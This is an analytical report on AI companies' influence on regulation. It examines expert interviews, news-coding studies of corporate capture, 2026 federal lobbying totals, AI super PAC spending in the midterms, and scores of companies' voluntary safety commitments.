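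Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and remedies policymakers consider. Experts said that companies regularly told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China. Companies also offered their own practices, such as Anthropic's early safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a starting point for rules. Some experts said that companies wanted governments to regulate particular uses of AI instead of general-purpose models, which would move duties from developers to deployers. Laufer and colleagues show how a developer could profit from such a rule.

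A former congressional staffer described a less obvious form of agenda-setting, in which companies prefer to argue about technical details because they know them better than any official does. The staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

Advocacy includes private meetings, dinners and informational events. One expert said elected officials feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing would look like a snub. Trade associations can make a position look like an industry consensus even when a few large members control the association. Wei and colleagues also cite press reports that many firms that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private. If so, studies of public submissions and endorsements will overstate firms' support for regulation.

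Academic capture is influence over what researchers study and which of them become prominent. Universities cannot afford the computing power needed to study large models, so many researchers depend on companies for it. The former staffer pointed out that a company can support people who already agree with it, for example by endowing a professorship, so it doesn't have to change anyone's mind. An AI ethics researcher recalled asking a group of critics at a conference on corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had.

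Information management mostly means withholding information. One expert gave the example of OpenAI, which disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. Companies have other reasons for secrecy, such as protecting their methods from competitors, but secrecy still leaves regulators less informed. Companies also publicize examples of responsible use that make regulation seem less necessary.

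Status gives AI companies influence because people defer to those who build AI or run the companies. One expert in Europe thought some politicians adopted executives' views because they wanted to be near "the cool tech CEO". Companies also try to influence the media by sponsoring articles and co-hosting events, although two interviewees with experience in Congress said news outlets can be very hostile to technology firms.

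Experts disagreed about how much the revolving door between government and industry mattered. Two independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who joined Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act. Another recalled that a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer had moved to Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI Insight Forum, a meeting of senators and technology leaders. The aide may have had nothing to do with the invitations.

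### Fear of weak rules, and what has changed

Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three interviews touched on firms using regulation to gain an advantage over competitors. In one, a think tank executive said that AI companies were not yet trying to do this because they had not successfully commercialized their products. In another, an economist thought the idea made no sense in an industry where training a single model could cost a billion dollars.

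This counts against Stigler's theory as an account of AI policy in early 2024, and against the later charge that Anthropic wanted rules to keep competitors out. But the former staffer did describe how a large firm could gain from regulation by asking the government to require what the firm already does, so that only its competitors have to spend money. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, which required little change from the company, fits this description.

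*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades. It opposes a central AI regulator for other reasons, including that lawyers, health care companies and other groups whose income AI threatens could also influence the regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes the more traditional view that lawmakers who rush to regulate will rely on dominant companies for expertise and end up serving them. Both fears could be justified, because an official who depends on companies for information may write a rule that is too weak or that suits only the largest of them.

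Most of the experts also did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. There was little policy to capture at the time, since the United States, the EU and the UK were not enforcing any rules written for general-purpose AI. The experts named 14 different goals for regulation, so they might not have agreed on which policies were against the public interest.

AI companies now have large businesses to protect, so the think tank executive's reason for dismissing barriers to competition is out of date. The economist's reason still holds, since training a frontier model remains very expensive.

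Companies now also have binding rules to influence. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. How much they must report depends on the definition of "serious incident", so a company could gain a lot from a small change in its wording. One expert predicted in 2024 that companies would hire more former officials once their profits depended on how an agency interpreted a line of law. Only four experts considered campaign money an important channel at the time, but it has become much more prominent with the arrival of AI super PACs.

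The argument about a race with China has also gained ground. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that many policymakers now believe that removing safety oversight will make their countries more secure by helping them dominate AI. In late 2025 President Trump signed an executive order meant to stop states from regulating AI. One would expect a policy like this if companies had succeeded in setting the agenda, but officials could have reached the same view on their own, since American politicians were worried about competition with China long before they thought about AI safety. We cannot tell from the 2024 interviews whether the same experts would now call US policy captured.

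### Patterns of influence in news reports

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for influence in news reports instead. The team, led from Trinity College Dublin, compiled a list of 27 mechanisms of corporate capture from earlier research and ten months of weekly discussions about the news. They then searched 100 articles for these mechanisms and found 249 instances.

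The articles came from two sets, which gave very different results. The researchers drew 25 at random from a collection they had built of articles about capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the final negotiations over the AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France.

| Found in the article | 25 articles from the team's collection | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
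| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| Claim that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |
| Complaint about red tape | 28% | 11% |
| Appeal to competitiveness | 24% | 8% |
| Average number of mechanisms per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |

Lobbying was more than ten times as common in the articles the team had collected as in the Reuters coverage. The Reuters figure does not mean that lobbying is rare, because reporters covering a summit write mainly about speeches and announcements, and most lobbying happens elsewhere. In 13 of the 17 interviews in the earlier study, interviewees treated advocacy as important, so coding ordinary news coverage probably misses much of what insiders notice.

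The most common category was influence over public discussion and knowledge, which includes publicity campaigns, exaggerated claims about AI and playing down its risks. The next was "elusion of law", in which companies disregarded laws on subjects such as privacy, copyright and competition, or interpreted them to suit themselves. Wei and colleagues' framework has no such category. Birhane and colleagues' selection of articles may have made elusion of law look more common than it is, because "antitrust" was one of the words that could qualify a Reuters headline for the sample, which would bring in stories about companies accused of breaking competition law.

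Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. Exact agreement is hard to reach with 27 options, but the coders' complete disagreement on about a third of the articles suggests that the definitions left much to judgment. For example, Mistral had partnered with Helsing, a German defence company, reportedly to build closer ties with the German government. One coder counted this as economic coercion of a government and the other didn't. They settled disagreements through discussion, and in this case they limited the category to explicit threats and dropped the label.

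The more serious problem is that an article could count as containing a mechanism of capture if a company merely lobbied or complained about unfair rules. Birhane and colleagues found at least one mechanism in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles, but most of the mechanisms they coded don't depend on any policy outcome. The count is therefore better evidence of how often journalists report attempts at influence than of capture. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, yet they conclude that policymakers should treat it as an emergency.

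The study received attention for comparing AI companies with the tobacco, pharmaceutical and oil industries, and the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* opens with this comparison. The parallels are real, since tobacco companies used preemption against laws they disliked, drug companies hired former officials, and oil companies paid for university research. But Birhane and colleagues coded no articles about those industries. They drew on studies of those industries to compile their list of mechanisms, so some resemblance was guaranteed before they read any news about AI.

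An industry can use the same techniques as tobacco companies without being as harmful. A wind turbine maker may also lobby, hire former officials and fund research. The tobacco industry is notorious mainly because it denied dangers it knew about. Some AI companies play down risks, but the heads of others have warned publicly that their own products could be catastrophic, which has no obvious parallel in the history of cigarettes.

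The interviews and news articles cannot show how often a channel of influence changes a policy. If a company lobbies on 20 clauses of a bill and gets its way on 2, journalists are likely to write about the 2 successes, and an insider will probably remember the more dramatic one. A researcher would also need to know about the 18 failures, and whether legislators would have made the 2 changes anyway.

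### Safety work as a way to avoid regulation

Companies can also influence regulation through the technology they build. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that tools presented as protecting the public can help companies escape existing laws or prevent new ones. They take their framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 about file-sharing software designed to get around copyright law. Wu distinguished between avoiding a law and changing it. He thought changing laws was mainly a matter for lobbyists, but Yew and Judge think technology can help do that too.

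The examples of avoidance mostly concern privacy. In 2018 Google made a deal with Mastercard to find out whether people who saw an advertisement online later bought the product in a shop. The companies compared encrypted records, so neither could read the other's customer data. This let Google argue that it was not handling identifiable personal information, even though it still learned which advertisements worked. In 2021 Google told the European Commission that some privacy-protecting methods of training AI would make it hard to show compliance with the data requirements in the draft AI Act.

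Yew and Judge's examples of changing the law are more relevant to AI safety. Google asked the Commission to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, sought similar exemptions from California's SB 1047. These requests may not have been decisive, because many independent programmers and non-profits also had reasons to want an exemption.

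Yew and Judge's argument is strongest on safety testing. In 2023 OpenAI described methods for testing AI risks as "nascent", and Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047 gave the same reason for not legislating "too prescriptively, too early". Yet both companies relied on such tests in their safety frameworks to decide which safeguards a model needed. Yew and Judge think companies benefit from describing the tests as rigorous enough for voluntary commitments but too immature for law. Companies then fund more research on testing, and government institutes take part, which makes the voluntary system look more credible.

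AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes a similar sequence in 2024. The US government signed agreements with developers on safety research, and then much of the industry fought SB 1047, though the bill applied only to the largest developers.

Yew and Judge acknowledge that the tools may still protect people, so the disagreement is about whether companies' safety work took the place of stronger rules. The best reply to the claim that it did is that immature science can be a good reason to wait before setting rules. A law that named particular tests in 2023 could have tied developers to tests that newer models soon made useless. Voluntary frameworks have also not prevented legislation. SB 53 made them a legal duty, and Anthropic later backed mandatory independent testing in Massachusetts, which a company that wanted testing to remain voluntary would have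 had no reason to do.

This reply answers only part of the argument. SB 53 lets developers largely decide what their frameworks contain, so companies' voluntary practices may have determined what the law requires, even though they did not prevent it. A company that says testing is too immature for legislation should be able to say what would make it mature enough. If it keeps giving that reason even as the tests improve, Yew and Judge's explanation becomes more convincing.

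### Which channels depend on the business model

Neither Wei and colleagues nor Birhane and colleagues compared firms by how they earn money. But some channels require only money, while others require a particular product or kind of customer. The next table is an inference from what a firm would need to use each channel.

| Channel | What a firm needs | Who can use it most easily |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying, donations, hiring former officials, advertising, research grants | Money | Any rich firm |
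| Giving researchers computing power or special access to models | Chips, data centres or closed models | Nvidia, cloud providers, closed developers |
| Withholding information about a model's abilities | A model that outsiders cannot inspect | Closed developers |
| Offering its own safety framework as the basis for a law | Advanced models and safety staff | Frontier developers |
| Seeking exemptions for open models | Released model weights | Meta, Mistral, Nvidia |
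| Using encryption to keep data outside privacy law | A business that profits from personal data | Google, Meta |
| Asking users to contact politicians, or threatening to withdraw a service | Many users who would miss the service | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft |

A firm's business model may affect what it asks for through the channels in the first row, but not whether it can use them. A chipmaker and an advertising company can hire the same lobbyist, so we can infer little about a firm's business model from its lobbying spending unless we also know what the lobbyists sought.

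Closed developers have an advantage with academics, apart from funding, because they control access to their models. A researcher may need the developer's cooperation to study a closed model in depth and may worry about losing it, whereas they can download an open-weight model and publish criticism of it without asking anyone. Open-weight developers can still keep their training data secret. Yew and Judge note that Meta called its Llama models open source, although critics disputed that they met the definition.

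Firms with many users could also appeal to them directly. One expert in the 2024 interviews worried that AI companies would copy Uber, which had sent its customers notifications about political disputes. OpenAI could reach far more voters this way than Anthropic could.

Some influence depends on neither wealth nor business model. Mistral is much smaller than its American competitors, but it helped turn the French government against binding duties in 2023. It was a French company and had the support of a former minister. Experts in Europe told Wei and colleagues that lobbyists there appealed to national interests to win better terms for local AI companies. Meta could not have made that argument to the French government, although it also released open-weight models.

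## Lobbying records and election spending

The experts interviewed in 2024 could say which channels of influence they thought mattered, but not how heavily companies used them. Official records exist for two of those channels in the United States, where companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying and super PACs must report their donors and spending.

### What lobbying reports contain

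A company that employs lobbyists reports each quarter roughly how much it spent lobbying the federal government, which bills and issues its lobbyists raised, and whether they contacted the House, the Senate or particular agencies. It does not have to report what it spent on each issue, or whether it supported or opposed a bill. The total also doesn't show that the company got what it wanted, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes.

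Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls in the third quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. The companies want opposite things from those controls, but their lobbying reports show little of this disagreement.

The table shows federal lobbying in 2026, in millions of dollars.

| Firm | January–March | April–June | July–September | Nine months |
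|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 | 19.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 | 5.6 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.15 | 4.7 |
| OpenAI | 1.02 | 1.2 | 1.53 | 3.8 |

The first-quarter figures come from *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026), except Nvidia's, which comes from The Tech Oversight Project. The second-quarter figures come from *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). For the third quarter, Meta's total comes from Semafor's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), and the other figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

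Meta spent more than the other three combined, but it is also a far larger company than Anthropic or OpenAI. In the third quarter, OpenAI spent about $1 on lobbying for every $6,500 of revenue, and Anthropic spent $1 for every $8,000. Meta spent about $1 for every $8,500 of its average quarterly revenue in 2025. Nvidia spent much less relative to its size, about $1 for every $25,000, also estimated from average quarterly revenue. Company size therefore explains much of the gap between Meta and the two AI developers, so Meta's higher total isn't evidence that advertising companies care more about AI rules.

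The subjects firms lobby on match their businesses more closely than the amounts they spend do. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists online child safety and privacy among Meta's main lobbying subjects. OpenAI lobbied on copyright and cloud computing, and later on antitrust protection for competitors that share information, which developers might need if they wanted to slow AI development together.

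Anthropic spent more than four times as much on lobbying in the first quarter as it had a year earlier. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) shows that the company's lobbying topics included military procurement and "acceptable use policy", which were central to its dispute with the Pentagon. Some of Anthropic's lobbying that quarter, and around the June shutdown of its models, was therefore probably about keeping its own products on sale. Its reports do not separate this lobbying from its work on safety laws.

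Even the spending totals are uncertain. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts combined third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 22% from the second quarter. The three companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million, up 31%. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia used the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two used the lobbying law's. The tax definition also covers state lobbying and appeals to the public, which makes Nvidia's figure hard to compare with the others. But the difference in definitions can't explain why POGO's total is higher than the sum of the figures the companies reported.

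POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms report separately to each company's own total. That total normally includes those fees already, so this would count them twice. The fees are large enough to matter. Mehlman Consulting reports that in the first quarter Anthropic paid outside firms $490,000 and OpenAI paid $330,000.

None of the three companies had a federal lobbyist four years earlier, according to Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington*. By the second quarter of 2026, those three, together with Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, had 324 by Issue One's count. Federal reports don't cover lobbying in state capitals, where OpenAI and Anthropic have backed opposing bills.

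Companies in the EU's transparency register estimate their lobbying costs for a whole year, usually as a range, so the figures can't be matched to quarterly American totals.

### Two networks in the midterms

Far more money went into the November 2026 midterm elections than into lobbying. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to industry-affiliated super PACs and to nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. The center campaigns for limits on election spending, but the scale of the gifts is not in doubt. By comparison, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together reported about $14 million of federal lobbying in nine months.

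Leading the Future, the larger of two rival networks, launched in August 2025. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale among its donors. The network wants a single federal framework instead of state AI laws, and a linked nonprofit announced a $10 million advertising campaign for such a framework. By April 2026 Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It passes money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that each received $10 million in the second quarter.

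Public First formed a few months later to oppose it. The network includes three super PACs and Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The network opposes federal preemption of state AI laws, although Anthropic's draft bill would displace some of them.

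*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept (Sledge, 2026), reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections. Yet the network put its own midterm spending at more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit, and the nonprofit had raised only about $40 million from donors other than Anthropic. The super PACs may have raised the difference themselves, or the total may include policy advertising that doesn't legally count as election spending. Either way, a restricted gift can still help candidates by paying for other work, which frees other donors' money for elections.

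Meta acted separately from other AI firms. Sludge (2026) reports that the company planned to spend $65 million through super PACs, and Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) says some of these aim to shape AI policy in Texas and California.

Anthropic's election gifts have supported AI regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore exaggerating, at least about election spending, when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

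### Company money and personal money

The next table separates gifts by companies from gifts by the people who own or run them.

| Donor | Recipient | Sum | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public First Action | At least $40 million | Company |
| Meta | Its own super PACs | $65 million planned | Company |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $50 million combined | Company and personal |
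| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Personal |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | A super PAC supporting President Trump | $25 million | Personal |
| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million | Personal |

OpenAI is missing from the table because it chose not to donate. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told CNN's Hadas Gold that the company wanted to keep control of its political spending and that AI policy should transcend partisan politics.

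By October 2026, OpenAI's executives were calling more forcefully for federal safety rules, while Leading the Future was supporting candidates who opposed restrictions. In Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to counter Leading the Future, accused some industry leaders of paying lip service to regulation. OpenAI replied that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity.

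That reply is accurate but settles little. Brockman co-founded OpenAI, helps run it and signed the White House's voluntary safety accord on its behalf, so his interests and the company's overlap heavily. Still, funding Leading the Future is compatible with wanting federal rules, because the group also asks for a national framework. The conflict is over how strict that framework should be. Two of the Republicans the group supported, Julia Letlow and Amanda McKinney, campaigned against "heavy-handed" regulation of AI and might well vote against rules that OpenAI now requests.

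Brockman gave his first $25 million months before OpenAI stepped up its calls for regulation. He later backed out of giving another $25 million, which NDTV Profit attributes to massive pushback from OpenAI's employees.

Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns xAI, put more than $445 million into the election, far more than either AI network spent. He also has business interests in rockets, cars and social media, so it would be a mistake to treat this as spending on AI policy.

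### Which races the networks chose

NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed (85%) won seats in Congress, compared with 10 of 17 (59%) for Public First. Two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled, so its final record could reach 43 of 48 (90%).

These win rates depend heavily on which candidates each group picked. A group whose money changed no votes would still expect about 43 winners out of 48 if it backed 40 candidates who each had a 97% chance of winning and 8 who had an even chance. Another such group would expect about 11 winners out of 17 if it backed 5 near-certain winners and 12 candidates with an even chance. The real networks did about as well as these hypothetical groups.

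Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, which can raise a group's overall success rate. The independent researcher Molly White (2026) shows this effect in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, using the results of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races, which White defines in *Election results* as those rated "Toss-up" or "Lean". Its success rate was 91% overall and 56% in competitive races. White also found that most of the money the crypto and AI networks together spent on competitive races backed losing candidates.

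The AI networks spent money in few such races in November. A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, citing WIRED, reports that most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost. The losing candidates included Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina and two Republican House candidates, Laurie Buckhout and Aaron Flint.

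Democrats did well almost everywhere, so those losses don't show that the money was useless. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, note that Trump had carried South Carolina by 18 points in 2024. Flint's case also shows how misleading the label "safe" can be. When Leading the Future first backed him, Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* described his Montana district as reliably Republican.

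Fox News also points out that a seat that is safe for a party in November can still have a competitive primary, where outside money could decide who gets the seat. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, mostly in races whose outcome was uncertain. Primary results are therefore a fairer comparison, and the networks' win rates in primaries are similar. CNBC reports that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face theirs. Public First's candidates had won 10 of 11. But some of these winners were probably favourites too.

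One of Public First's super PACs spent more than $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina, one of the races where the group has a better claim to have changed the result. The money could have decided the race if her victory was narrow, as NDTV Profit describes it, but probably did not if she "sailed to primary victory", as Miller and colleagues write.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

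The strongest evidence that election spending had an effect is the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, which connects a safety law, a large sum and a defeat more directly than any other race. In November 2025, Leading the Future made Alex Bores its first target because he had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. It spent $8 million against him in a race he could have won, and he lost.

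Bores lost despite having more outside money on his side, so money alone did not decide the race. Fortune (2026) puts spending in his favour by super PACs that support AI safety at $19 million, of which NDTV Profit attributes $15 million to Public First. Brad Carson, Public First's co-founder, had told NOTUS that his side would win even with half as much money as its opponents because it had public opinion behind it, but it lost this race with more than twice as much.

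Attack advertisements may work better than supportive ones, which would let $8 million in attacks outweigh $19 million in support. Bores might have lost anyway, in a field that included Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family. Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote. The supportive spending may even have hurt Bores, because it let Lasher present himself as the candidate who owed nothing to either AI company. On election night, Lasher told both companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them. Leading the Future began its campaign seven months before the vote, which left almost no earlier period for comparison.

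Even if the attacks defeated Bores, they did not change the RAISE Act, which was already law by the time of the primary. They could have mattered more as a warning to other legislators. Sacha Haworth of The Tech Oversight Project thinks the super PAC wanted to intimidate them out of taking up AI safety at all.

If that was the aim, the attack did the network considerable harm. NDTV Profit reports that Bores's defeat mobilized advocates of AI safety. Brockman withdrew $25 million, three times what the network had spent against Bores. In October another donor, the venture capitalist Ron Conway, said he would not give again. Two sponsors of state AI laws still won seats in Congress with Public First's support: Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

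### What the donors stood to gain

Andreessen Horowitz's election giving closely fits its business. A venture capital firm owns parts of many start-ups, so one light federal law would save money across its whole portfolio. Carvão and colleagues had already found that venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation in their 2025 submissions, and the election money adds evidence that they cared enough about the issue to spend on it.

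Meta's political donations fit its interests as an advertising company, but they may have little to do with catastrophic risk. Lau and colleagues report that Meta and Google were both challenging a California law that restricts social media feeds for minors. A super PAC that helps elect friendly state legislators could help Meta on social media regulation as much as on frontier model regulation.

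The business model is a weaker explanation for why people connected to OpenAI and Anthropic funded opposite sides, since the two companies now earn money in similar ways. White told Michigan Public that the contest between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition" between the two companies and their different approaches to safety. Competition could explain why each side wanted to beat the other, but not why Anthropic's side asked for stricter rules. Its founders' beliefs are a more likely reason, though Anthropic could also gain from state laws that bind its rivals.

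None of this shows how the money affects safety rules. A super PAC may support a sure winner in the hope of goodwill later, but this does not work reliably. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries in the House, has called for federal guardrails. On the other side, Wiener and Rutinel wrote AI laws before Public First helped elect them, so their future votes for regulation will not be evidence that the group's money changed their minds.

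The effect of money spent to block a law would be especially hard to detect. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so opponents can win by persuading only 41 senators. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the outgoing Congress. Most bills fail, including those that no super PAC has opposed. To credit Leading the Future with stopping an AI bill, a researcher would need to find senators who would otherwise have voted for it.

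## Measures of commitments kept and safety research published

Lobbying reports and election filings show what companies spend on changing the rules, but not how carefully they build their models. A company could oppose a safety bill and still test its models thoroughly. Researchers have looked at conduct more directly by scoring whether companies kept their voluntary commitments, grading their safety practices and counting the safety research they publish. If business models shape companies' conduct as well as their lobbying, companies that earn money in similar ways should get similar results.

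### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, to protect unreleased model weights and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on whether they kept these promises.

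The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They split the commitment on model weights, for example, into three: whether the company has security practices for its weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

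Two researchers scored every company on every question, and they initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%). About half of the final answers were yes, so two people guessing would have agreed about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore about 0.5, a moderate level. The White House's vague wording was a main cause of the disagreements. For example, the White House never explained what "protecting children" required, and Meta earned that point for working with child-safety groups even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

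OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would probably have done anyway to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

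Apple's score makes it look worse than it probably was. Four of the 30 questions concerned watermarks and other ways to identify AI-made sound and images. Companies that made no image or audio models generally got all four points automatically, but Apple made such models and got none. Its total was four points, so a company could have matched it just by not making them.

Companies did worst on securing model weights. According to the study's text, eleven of the sixteen scored zero and the average was 17%. The study's tables instead give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23% and Palantir's overall score from 37% to 47%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three possible points.

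A company that sells metered access has a strong commercial reason to protect its weights, because a thief could sell the same model without having paid to train it. Yet Cohere and Inflection, which also sold access to their models, scored zero. They may have had good security but not described it, since the details could help an attacker. Meta's zero is also hard to interpret, because Meta had already published the weights of its main model, though the commitment also covered unreleased weights.

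### Regrouping the scores by business model

Wang and colleagues did not compare business models, but their published scores make such a comparison possible. The next table uses the totals from the study's tables and groups the companies by the main way their AI work earned money at the end of 2024.

| Business model | Points out of 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Selling models or chatbots | OpenAI 25, Anthropic 24, Cohere 13, Inflection 11, Stability AI 11 | 84 / 5 = 16.8 (56%) |
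| Advertising | Google 23, Meta 20 | 43 / 2 = 21.5 (72%) |
| Cloud computing | Microsoft 22, Amazon 20 | 42 / 2 = 21 (70%) |
| Business software and data services | IBM 16, Salesforce 15, Palantir 14, Scale AI 12, Adobe 11 | 68 / 5 = 13.6 (45%) |
| Chips and devices | Nvidia 15, Apple 4 | 19 / 2 = 9.5 (32%) |

Companies that sell models scored below the advertising and cloud companies on average, even though they have the most direct reason to satisfy customers who care about safety. Their scores also varied greatly. Anthropic scored almost twice as high as Cohere, although both sold model access mainly to businesses.

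To compare this grouping with other explanations, we can calculate how much of the variation in scores each one accounts for. The squared distances of the sixteen companies from the overall average of 16 points add up to 512. If every company had scored exactly its group's average, they would add up to

5 × 0.8² + 2 × 5.5² + 2 × 5² + 5 × 2.4² + 2 × 6.5² = 227

Business model therefore accounts for 227/512, or 44%, of the variation. But sorting sixteen companies into five groups at random would account for 27% on average, so this is weak evidence. The same calculation gives the other figures in the next table.

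| Grouping | Share of variation | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Business model (five groups) | 44% | 27% |
| Member of the Frontier Model Forum or not | 75% | 7% |
| Signed in July 2023 or later | 54% | 7% |
| Annual revenue above $100 billion or not | 3% | 7% |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association for AI safety. Its six members (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Early signatories also scored well, but six of the seven were forum members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, though Microsoft had hired away most of its staff in early 2024.

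Most of this difference probably reflects which companies joined the forum rather than the effect of joining. The researchers awarded one point largely for forum membership, but that explains less than one of the ten points separating members from other companies. Members were more likely to be training frontier models, and so to have both dangerous capabilities to test for and the staff to test them. The early signatories may also have had more say over the text, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fitted those companies' existing practices better.

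Company size explains almost none of the variation in scores, mainly because Apple, one of the largest companies, came last. Without Apple, companies with revenue above $100 billion averaged 67%, compared with 51% for smaller ones.

Disclosure habits are harder to rule out. Seven of the questions concern public reporting, and companies that did well on those also tended to do well on the other 23 (the correlation is 0.66, or 0.54 without Apple). But companies also had to publish evidence to earn points on those 23, so a higher score could mean that a company does more or only that it tells the public more.

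### The AI Safety Index

In July 2026 seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They considered 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, governance and "existential safety", which covers companies' plans for keeping control of very capable AI. The institute gave them public evidence gathered up to June 3 and the companies' answers to a survey. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

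Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports which companies did not answer the survey. The table combines that information with the grades.

| Company | Overall grade and score | Information sharing | Existential safety | Leading models | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | D+ | Closed | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | D+ | Closed | Yes |
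| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | D | Closed | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F | Mixed | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | Open-weight | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D | F | Mostly open-weight | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | Closed | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | Open-weight | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | F | Many open-weight | No |

The letter grades make some small differences look larger than they are. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition, but its score is only 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+.

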